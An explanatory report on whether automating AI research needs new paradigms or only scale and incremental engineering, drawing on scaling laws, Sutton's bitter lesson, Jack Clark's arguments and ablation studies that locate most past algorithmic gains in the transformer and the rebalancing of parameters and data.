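# Does automating AI research require new paradigms, or are scale and incremental improvements enough?

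## What the question asks

Automating AI research means using AI systems to develop new AI systems. The work consists largely of writing code, training models and comparing the results, and by 2026 AI systems did a large share of the coding. Whether they can take over the rest depends partly on how AI advances. Today's systems may already have most of the necessary skills if progress comes mainly from more computation and many modest improvements, but they may not if it depends on occasional changes of approach.

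Suppose an AI company assigns an AI system to build its own successor. The system writes reliable code, launches hundreds of experiments at once and adjusts settings until the results stop improving, but it has no original ideas and tries only variations on published work. How much better than itself can it make the successor, and can the successor then do the same? Some researchers expect it to get a long way, because they think most past progress came from this kind of labour. Others expect a few rounds of gains and then a stall, until somebody has an idea as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, leans towards the first view in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he argues that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need them to automate its own development.

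### Compute, scaling laws and effective compute

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network reads up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, while the training procedure nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. They then freeze the parameters and put the model into use. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes this sequence as the current paradigm. It adds that the stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining,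 or more.

Compute is the amount of calculation used, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per training token, so pretraining a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and hence its compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

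L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable, and the other two terms are the error from having a finite model and finite data. With the constants that Hoffmann's team fitted, the one-billion-parameter model above has a loss about 0.89 above the floor. Multiplying both its parameters and its data by ten raises compute a hundredfold and lowers the excess loss to about 0.44. Halving the excess again takes roughly another hundredfold increase in compute, so scaling is predictable, within limits, but very expensive.

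Better methods reach the same loss with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months.

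Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying actual compute by algorithmic efficiency. Say a company spends 2.5 times as much on hardware as it did last year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, so it has 3.75 times the compute. Its researchers have also found a training recipe that needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss. The new model should be as good as one trained with last year's recipe on 3.75 × 3 = 11.25 times last year's compute. Genewein and colleagues use these yearly growth rates and round the product down to ten. All three factors are uncertain. Another estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold a year, which would double the product.

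The multiplication only works if the new recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Many recipes do, but a few save a larger factor as compute grows, and these matter a great deal for what counts as a new paradigm.

### The research loop

Researchers develop new recipes by repeating a loop of steps. One small example involves the activation function, the simple formula that a unit in a neural network applies to its input before passing the result on. For years a common choice was GeLU, but many newer models use SwiGLU instead. To make that change, somebody had to choose a problem (reaching the same loss with less compute) and form an idea (a function in which one signal controls how much of another gets through). They then had to write a short implementation and train networks with and without the change. Next they had to interpret the results and rule out other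 explanations, such as a learning rate that happened to suit one version. Finally, they had to decide whether to use the change in a training run many thousands of times larger.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues repeated the middle of this loop in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters with each function at several learning rates, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. SwiGLU was 1.17 times as efficient, even after they adjusted for its extra parameters.

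Implementing experiments, running them and tuning their settings are engineering. Choosing the problem, coming up with the idea and deciding what to scale are research, and people in the field call skill at these choices research taste. Interpreting results is partly engineering, such as plotting them and checking for bugs, and partly research, such as recognizing that an odd result suggests a new direction. The boundary also depends on the compute budget, because a company with unlimited compute could test every idea at full size and would hardly need to choose well. Real companies cannot do this, and small trials can mislead them because some ideas help only at large scale.

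AI systems have advanced furthest on the engineering steps because experiments in AI research are carried out entirely in code, with no wet lab to wait for. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) points out that the work consists of training scripts, launch commands and logs. There is less evidence about the remaining steps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and barely test generating and prioritising ideas. They do cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and sometimes beat human experts. This is a real research skill, though choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a new one. Some engineering also remains hard, such as keeping a very large training run working, which takes rules of thumb and improvised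 fixes. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems help with this.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the gap more precisely. Automated research systems work best where people have already supplied a way to represent the problem, an evaluation and a criterion for success. The system in the opening example is therefore plausible, since it resembles existing research agents but can work somewhat longer.

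### What counts as a new paradigm

An innovation is a new paradigm, or conceptual shift, if it changes what further scaling can achieve or makes it possible to scale a new input. An incremental advance improves results within an existing approach, usually by a modest factor, without doing either of these things. People or programs can find such advances by varying and testing known parts.

The newer activation function in modern transformers is a clear incremental advance. Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer at a range of sizes, along with a version that reverted four later refinements, including the activation function. Their fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss above the floor by about 19 per cent for the modern network and about 18.5 per cent for the older one. Scaling was almost equally effective with and without the refinements, and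 they gave developers nothing new to scale.

The transformer itself, by contrast, counts as a new paradigm here because its advantage over the earlier design grows with scale. Before it, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In the same experiments, a tenfold increase in compute cut the LSTM's excess loss by only about 14 per cent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gap at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and at 352 times at those of 2023 for an early form of transformer. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation. The difference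 in how fast loss falls with compute is better supported.

A new input to scale is a different case. The usual example is the compute a model uses while answering. Genewein and colleagues observe that increasing it raises capability partly independently of the model's size, so a developer who could not afford a larger training run could still get better answers by letting the model run longer.

Some advances are hard to classify as either new paradigms or incremental improvements. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws that led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and Ho and colleagues calculate that this cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. The saving keeps growing at larger scales,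 so the correction changes how much developers gain from scaling. But the team made it by measuring an old relationship more carefully, without inventing a new kind of network, and an unimaginative system with enough compute might have done the same.

Authors disagree about whether mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network, is paradigm-shifting or incremental. Clark names it alongside the transformer as a paradigm-shifting idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that it improves training by at most a factor of two. They treat that factor as constant, which would make the design incremental, but say newer ways of increasing the number of experts may change this conclusion.

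Part of the wider dispute is about what "paradigm" means. Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. They class continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning during use without losing earlier skills, as an evolution of the current paradigm, since a large community already works on it. But by the definition above it would be a new paradigm, because it would let developers scale a model's experience in use. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses a stricter definition still, counting only discoveries that reframe a whole conceptual landscape, and it is doubtful that even the transformer meets that standard. Two people could therefore expect the same invention and still disagree about whether AI needs a new paradigm, so it usually helps to ask which invention each thinks is missing.

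### Three questions in one

Even with the word settled, the dispute runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Was past progress in AI mostly incremental? Historical data can answer this, as can experiments that retrain old designs.
- Does future progress need new paradigms? This is a forecast about how close present methods are to their ceiling.
- Could AI systems produce new paradigms themselves? Here the evidence is what such systems have come up with so far.

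Only the forecast matters for the system in the opening example, because the example rules out original ideas. The historical record is relevant to the forecast but doesn't settle it, since the present approach could be near its limit even if past progress came from steady small gains, and no further leap may be needed even if it came from rare ones.

The answers people give also do not fit neatly on one side. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach human-level AI without further ingredients, most of which they expect to be evolutionary. Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains they can account for to two changes, the transformer and the 2022 rebalancing of parameters and data, and suspect that future progress may likewise depend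 on new architectures. They do not address whether an AI system could find one, so a reader could accept their account and still expect automation to continue without a pause, provided AI systems soon become inventive enough. Clark thinks the field has advanced mostly through unglamorous engineering. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. If that does not happen, he will conclude that the current paradigm has some basic deficiency and that people will have to invent the way past it.

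There is also a middle answer on whether AI systems could produce paradigm shifts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it plausible that research agents will be good at raising benchmark scores and worse at major breakthroughs. They add that a narrow system working to improve a benchmark score might still find something larger by accident, such as a highly data-efficient learning method that keeps updating a model while people use it. A system could then produce a new paradigm without the kind of insight people usually credit for one.

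## The bitter lesson and the argument that engineering is enough

Researchers who expect computation and steady engineering to carry AI forward often cite an essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case one of the few ways to improve results is to build in human knowledge of the task. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

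### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used special hardware to search through huge numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls them complaining that brute force was not how people played. Go took another 20 years. Programs there combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is.

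Speech recognition followed the same pattern earlier. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the most likely words from the sound. The statistical entrants used much more computation and won. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs to search for specific features, such as edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn which features to use from data, and Sutton says they build in only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few related assumptions.

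He infers a repeating pattern from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and pleases them. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation through search or learning. These two methods seem to him to scale without limit. He advises researchers to build in only the methods a system needs to make discoveries itself.

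Sutton's four fields are a small sample, and he picked them knowing which methods had won. He does not count the general methods that failed despite plenty of computation, or the human knowledge that lasted. The essay is therefore a good warning against one kind of research, but weaker support for a general law about AI research.

Sutton also doesn't claim that ideas are unnecessary. Self-play with a learned value function, hidden Markov models and convolution were all ideas. He writes that hand-built knowledge lost out once computation was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", and somebody had to find that means. He objects specifically to ideas that build the designers' conclusions about a subject into a system.

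Even in the history Sutton describes, incremental work on the favoured approach stopped producing progress and a different approach replaced it. In chess, moving from encoded knowledge to deep search changed what extra computation could achieve, so it was a new paradigm in the previous section's terms. Sutton does not say how many more such changes are needed, or whether a person has to make them.

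### Clark's argument from perspiration

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity, which took a radical rethinking of physics. He says people occasionally have an idea that transforms the field, but the rest of the time they take a system that works, scale up some part of it such as the data or the compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it again. For example, a company might train a model with ten times its previous compute and find that the training becomes unstable halfway through. Its engineers trace the instability to one component, change it and restart, which takes skill and patience but rarely an unexpected insight.

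Clark says much of the remaining research consists of running known experiments with different settings. Researchers use intuition to help choose which settings to vary, but he thinks AI systems can learn to choose too, and he cites neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, as an early version. He quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is one per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and argues, partly from benchmark results in coding and in reproducing research, that AI systems have become very good at the perspiration. They can also work alone for longer, so they can string more of these tasks together. He concludes that even fairly uncreative systems can probably improve themselves, though more slowly than systems capable of new insights.

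Clark acknowledges that AI's lack of radical ideas so far is a weak point in the argument. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with a play known as Move 37. Writing in May 2026, Clark had seen no more impressive insight from AI in the decade since, which he took as a mildly discouraging sign. He still thinks models may become creative enough to replace human researchers if scaling trends continue.

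One reader objected that current models would automate the work of junior researchers but not taste or creativity. The reader argued that the space of possible experiments is huge, and that creativity narrows the search so much that systems without it would speed up research only modestly. Clark replied that his own uncertainty was about the line between engineering and invention. He was very confident about further gains in engineering and thought the evidence was thinnest for paradigm-shifting insights, which he noted are rare in any case. He added that even if AI never got meaningfully better at research, he would expect major changes, such as companies that move faster and need less labour. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that an AI system could build its own successor.

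### Share of effort and share of progress

Edison's percentages describe how the hours are spent, which is a poor guide to what caused the progress. Suppose a research team spends 99 per cent of its hours on routine work. Over a year this yields 20 small improvements, each of which cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.1. The remaining hours yield one idea that cuts it by a factor of four. The small improvements multiply to a factor of about 6.7, and the idea raises the year's total to about 27. The idea took one per cent of the hours but produced about 42 per cent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. With the same split of hours, other invented numbers could make the idea's share negligible or dominant.

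How researchers divide their time is also uncertain. Another of Clark's readers guessed that the best researchers spend about 20 per cent of their time on execution and 80 per cent on choosing what to do. Neither this figure nor Edison's is based on measurements of AI research.

Dividing the credit becomes harder still if rare ideas keep the routine work productive. Suppose that small improvements to any one approach can save at most a factor of ten in compute, and that each year's routine work captures half of the remaining savings, again on a logarithmic scale. The first year reduces compute by a factor of about 3.2, the second by 1.8, the third by 1.3 and the fourth by less than 1.2. Then somebody finds a new approach that is no better than the old one at first but can itself be improved tenfold. Every later gain comes from routine work, so a simple tally would give the idea no credit,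 even though progress would nearly have stopped without it. Automating the routine work would not remove this dependence, because a team that did four years of work in one would use up most of the possible savings sooner and then have to wait for the next idea.

Clark has some good answers. One is that a good idea can stay productive for a very long time. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether successes such as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had felt like new breakthroughs. Sutton pointed back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that used temporal difference learning, a technique he had published in 1988. A program using this technique learns from changes in its own forecast of the result. If capturing a piece raises a chess program's forecast of winning, for instance, that rise immediately reinforces the capture.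 Sutton called AlphaGo in some sense a mere scaling up of TD-Gammon, though he added that it took a great deal of scaling and a further innovation in the search. If today's approach stays productive for as long, unoriginal systems could do useful work on it for years.

Another answer is that some important ideas come out of routine work, as the 2022 rebalancing of parameters and data did. Clark's argument also requires only that routine gains last until some later model becomes inventive. But this assumes that present methods will eventually produce inventiveness, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

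On Sutton's account of computer chess, a team that ran Clark's loop on a program full of human chess knowledge would have improved it for a while but still lost to programs that relied on search. A team that ran the same loop on a search program would have won. The loop improves whatever system it starts from, so Clark's conclusion depends on which of the two programs today's language models resemble.

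### Sutton on language models

Patel told Sutton that people had used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models, and seemed surprised that Sutton did not consider them a clear example of it. Sutton called it an interesting question. He said language models use massive computation, at least until they reach the limits of the internet's text, but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. They improve as developers add more of that knowledge, which fits the early part of the pattern his essay describes. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he would count as another instance of the lesson.

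Sutton argued that experience gives an agent a standard of correctness, because an agent that acts in the world can predict what will happen, observe the result and correct itself. A language model learns what a person would say, and it can't find out from an ordinary conversation whether its answer was right. Patel replied that reinforcement learning on top of a language model seemed to be working, since such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton set mathematics aside as a special case, because a system can have the definite goal of finding a proof, and the work is computation that doesn't depend on how the physical world behaves.

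Patel then made what is probably the best case for the present approach. He agreed that most future computation would go into learning from experience, but asked why a language model could not be the starting point. Sutton said that starting with human knowledge is not bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He guessed that researchers become psychologically locked in to the approach they know. Automated researchers would have no careers to defend, which might make them quicker to abandon a failing approach. But the system described at the start of this report tries only variations on published work, so it would inherit the approaches the field had already chosen.

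His objection to starting from human knowledge fits awkwardly with an essay he had written a few months earlier with David Silver. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly exhausted as a source of improvement, and that agents must generate their own. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a computer-checkable formal language. Human knowledge gave it a useful start, in the form of about 100,000 proofs written by people, and it then generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

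The two authors also concede that the earlier, purer form of reinforcement learning mastered board games and video games but never moved from simulations with a clear score to open-ended real problems, and that training on human text gave AI the breadth this approach lacked. In their view the field gave up too much in exchange, above all agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They argue that if human experts judge an agent's proposals in advance, it cannot find strategies that the experts undervalue. They want agents to learn from measured consequences instead.

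AI research is unusually well placed to provide these signals. A training experiment produces a loss regardless of what anyone thought of the idea beforehand, and Silver and Sutton list error rates among suitable signals. They also suggest that slow physical experiments may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement, and this brake is weaker where the experiments consist of code. A system for improving AI could therefore learn from experience, in something like Sutton's sense, well before a system for testing medicines could, for example, though it would still learn only from the results it measured.

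Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about present methods than Sutton often sounds. They believe today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation for the change they describe, although they call it a paradigm shift. Developers have since moved some way in this direction by using far more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining, though they usually start from a language model, as Patel recommended.

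Sutton himself has kept calling for new ideas. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview published in Japanese, he said that more compute is useful but is not the core of intelligence, and that AI still needs breakthroughs. He restated the bitter lesson in a talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he again urged researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and leave the discovery of particular facts to the agent. He also presented OaK (options and knowledge), a design in which an agent sets its own sub-problems and learns skills for solving them. He said that nobody can yet build it in full and that human-level general AI might be five, ten or even 20 years away.

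Sutton now has a commercial interest in this view. He left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver had made a similar move in January, when he left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Sutton doubted language models before he founded his company. He recently estimated that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but the estimate, which appears on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, comes without any method for measuring the other three quarters.

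Both sides can fairly cite Sutton. He supports the claim that general methods with more computation beat hand-built knowledge, but he also thinks the field still lacks some of the general methods it needs. That puts him closer to the people who expect new paradigms.

### Where the human ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's 2019 essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into the design of the systems. His main example is convolution, which people designed into image networks so that they would recognise an object wherever it appeared. He reckoned that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also had to choose each network's architecture and training procedure. Networks made mistakes when their designers left out knowledge that people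 rely on. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no human would do because people know that stop signs are red. In his view, collecting and labelling enough images to teach the network about colour would be just another way of building knowledge in.

A commenter on Brooks's post sensibly replied that both men were right. Researchers had learned that filters trained on data beat filters designed by hand, as Sutton says. But they still gain by building in constraints that rule out wrong answers without ruling out right ones, and the commenter expected the best systems always to combine learning with such constraints. Sutton argued in the Patel interview that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. That is strong evidence about games, where a program can play itself without limit and the rules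 determine who won. It is weaker evidence about tasks without a clear score, where Silver and Sutton admit that reinforcement learning had stalled.

Brooks also thought the cost of computation would make Sutton's advice impractical, because chips were improving more slowly and consumed too much power. So far he has been wrong about this limit, as scaling has continued, mostly because companies spend more each year. But he was right that universities would be unable to train models at this scale. His complaint about power is also still partly valid. He compared the roughly 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needs for computation with the 20 watts of a human brain, and Constantin reports that Sutton's new company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

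For automated research, Brooks's list of what people applied their ingenuity to is more useful than his conclusion. To build its successor, an AI system would have to design the architectures, data sets and training procedures on that list. Much of this work is the trial and error that Clark describes. Sutton described it similarly to Patel, saying that nothing in the standard training algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers tried different versions until they found one that did. An AI system can also work this way, and it can run many more trials than a person.

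Patel raised a possibility that the 2019 essay does not cover. He suggested that hand-crafted solutions lost in the past because researchers' labour grew much more slowly than computation. Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as the compute that runs them, and detailed tuning by millions of them might become worthwhile. Sutton doubted that adding other agents' expertise would beat learning from experience. But he also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years. If so, the essay is weak evidence about what large numbers of automated researchers could achieve, and measurements of where AI's past gains came from are better evidence.

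## What experiments show about where past gains came from

The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient within a decade. An automated researcher without original ideas would have good prospects if that gain came from hundreds of small refinements, but worse ones if most of it came from one or two large advances.

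### How Ho and colleagues reached 22,000

Ho and colleagues estimated this figure without retraining old models. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and used the roughly 230 for which they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then fitted a scaling law like the one Hoffmann's team had published, except that each parameter and training token counts for more in a later model. If a 2020 model does as well as a 2018 model twice its size, with the same data, the formula treats each newer parameter as worth two older ones. The growth of these multipliers over time gives the rate of progress.

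Ho and colleagues tried many variants of the formula. In the version of their study presented at NeurIPS 2024, the median estimate across these variants was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 7.5 months. At that rate, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 (2^14.4). Later writers, including Gundlach and colleagues, date the gain from 2012, but the calculation starts in 2014.

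Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Their interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, and a halving time of 22.5 months would give a gain of only about 28-fold over nine years. Their formula also can't separate better algorithms from better data, because either one makes each token appear to count for more.

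The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could badly distort the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

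Ho still thinks progress has been fast. His best guess, including training after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. But he struggles to see what gains that large could consist of. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. At tenfold a year, it would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different.

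### Changing one part at a time

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one component of a system and measures how much worse the system becomes. The activation-function test described earlier was one, and Gundlach and colleagues ran similar tests on other components of the same small transformer. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

The gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network) from after each block of calculations to before it. AdamW, a popular rule for adjusting parameters during training, cut compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing the order of the tokens, cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a simpler normalisation formula by a factor of 1.09. Different schedules for changing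 the learning rate differed by less than five per cent. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran a similar test on small models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and got a combined gain of at most 3.5 from such refinements.

Most earlier work assumed that such gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold saving make a sixfold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four refinements at once. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. The researchers compare reverting a single refinement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

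The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues note that individual training runs would have given 2.7 and 5.9. The single-component gains also appear to come from individual runs, so it is probably fairer to compare 3.55 with 2.7 than with 1.33. The gains overlap, but perhaps only modestly.

In either case the total is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9 by published estimates for improvements they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of roughly 290.

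### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by dropping the assumption that an innovation saves compute by the same factor at every scale. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss and a new method needs C/f, then f is the compute-equivalent gain. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is the same for every C, and scale-dependent otherwise. Sanderson and colleagues had proposed the same distinction a little earlier, using the terms compute-independent and compute-dependent. In their small tests, the compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

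The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their LSTMs and transformers show how f behaves:

- modern transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The estimated loss floor is 1.9. The exponents matter most because they determine how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement that a transformer gets from ten times as much. The transformer's lead therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute, rising from 7.9 to 29 and then, at 2017 compute levels, to about 77.

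Other evidence supports the 2017 figure reasonably well. Sanderson and colleagues reexamined the translation results in the original transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. A comparison with a larger transformer gave a factor of about 50. Ho and colleagues cite a 61-fold reduction in training compute that Hernandez and Brown found on a similar task, but their own statistical estimate was only 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 46. However, their formula assumed that the transformer cut the excess loss by a fixed percentage, so it would have missed most of an advantage that grows with scale.

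In their 2023 estimate, which assumes a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues divided the total gain over the LSTM into three parts. They credited the transformer with a factor of 352, but this is for an early transformer without later refinements and with the poor balance of parameters and data that OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws recommended. They counted the refinements and the better balance separately, as the table shows. Multiplying them back in puts the modern transformer about 1,700 times ahead of the LSTM, which is the number to compare with 77.

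| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the rebalancing, account for 88 per cent of the total. The remaining gap of about 6.5-fold to Ho and colleagues' figure could come from better data, other innovations or errors in either estimate.

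The savings from rebalancing also depend on scale, but for a different reason. The slopes in the 2020 rule were wrong because the OpenAI team had used small models, left some parameters out of the count and kept one training setting fixed as the models grew. The error hardly mattered at small scale, but it grew as developers extrapolated the rule further beyond its data. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10^24. These figures assume a developer who followed the old rule exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

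### Progress relative to what?

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the answer depends on which design is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same methods but about four times as much compute each time. Compared with an LSTM, its design becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the design shows no improvement, because it is twice as efficient at every scale.

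Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence, meaning that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Researchers could keep measuring rapid progress from a fixed starting point while finding nothing that improves on current models. Measured progress also depends on the amount of compute. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for might total only 20-fold over the whole period, compared with their estimate of 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

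Their example assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth a constant factor of two, which may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale. But if either is right, the company in the example would be improving even compared with an ordinary transformer, and the field would have made at least three scale-dependent advances by 2023, though the general point about baselines would still hold.

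### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Their largest transformers needed only on the order of 10^17 FLOP, so their 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes become large errors at that distance. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, and kept the curves matched to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The total is therefore very uncertain. It is more certain that the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain, because they did so in every version.

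The LSTM's slope is probably the weakest part. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might close some of the gap. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training transformers, until a later study found settings at which the two perform almost equally well. The transformer's slope varies too. Hoffmann's team measured 0.154 with different text and a different tokeniser, compared with 0.093 here.

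The 2023 budget comes from the average trend among notable models, but the leading models used far more compute, about 10^25 FLOP according to Ho and colleagues. If the curves hold at that scale, the leading developers gained more from the transformer than the table suggests.

Counting FLOP also misses innovations that make training faster, more stable or possible at all. FlashAttention, for instance, performs the same operations as standard attention but runs faster because it uses memory better. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and everything after 2023, including reasoning models and their heavier use of reinforcement learning.

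### A rare idea that was cheap to find

On this evidence, people who expect new paradigms are right about where the gains started. One change of architecture produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Researchers had tried many variations on the LSTM, but most brought little benefit. A system that could only tune LSTMs would probably have hit the same limits, and more experiments might not have helped much.

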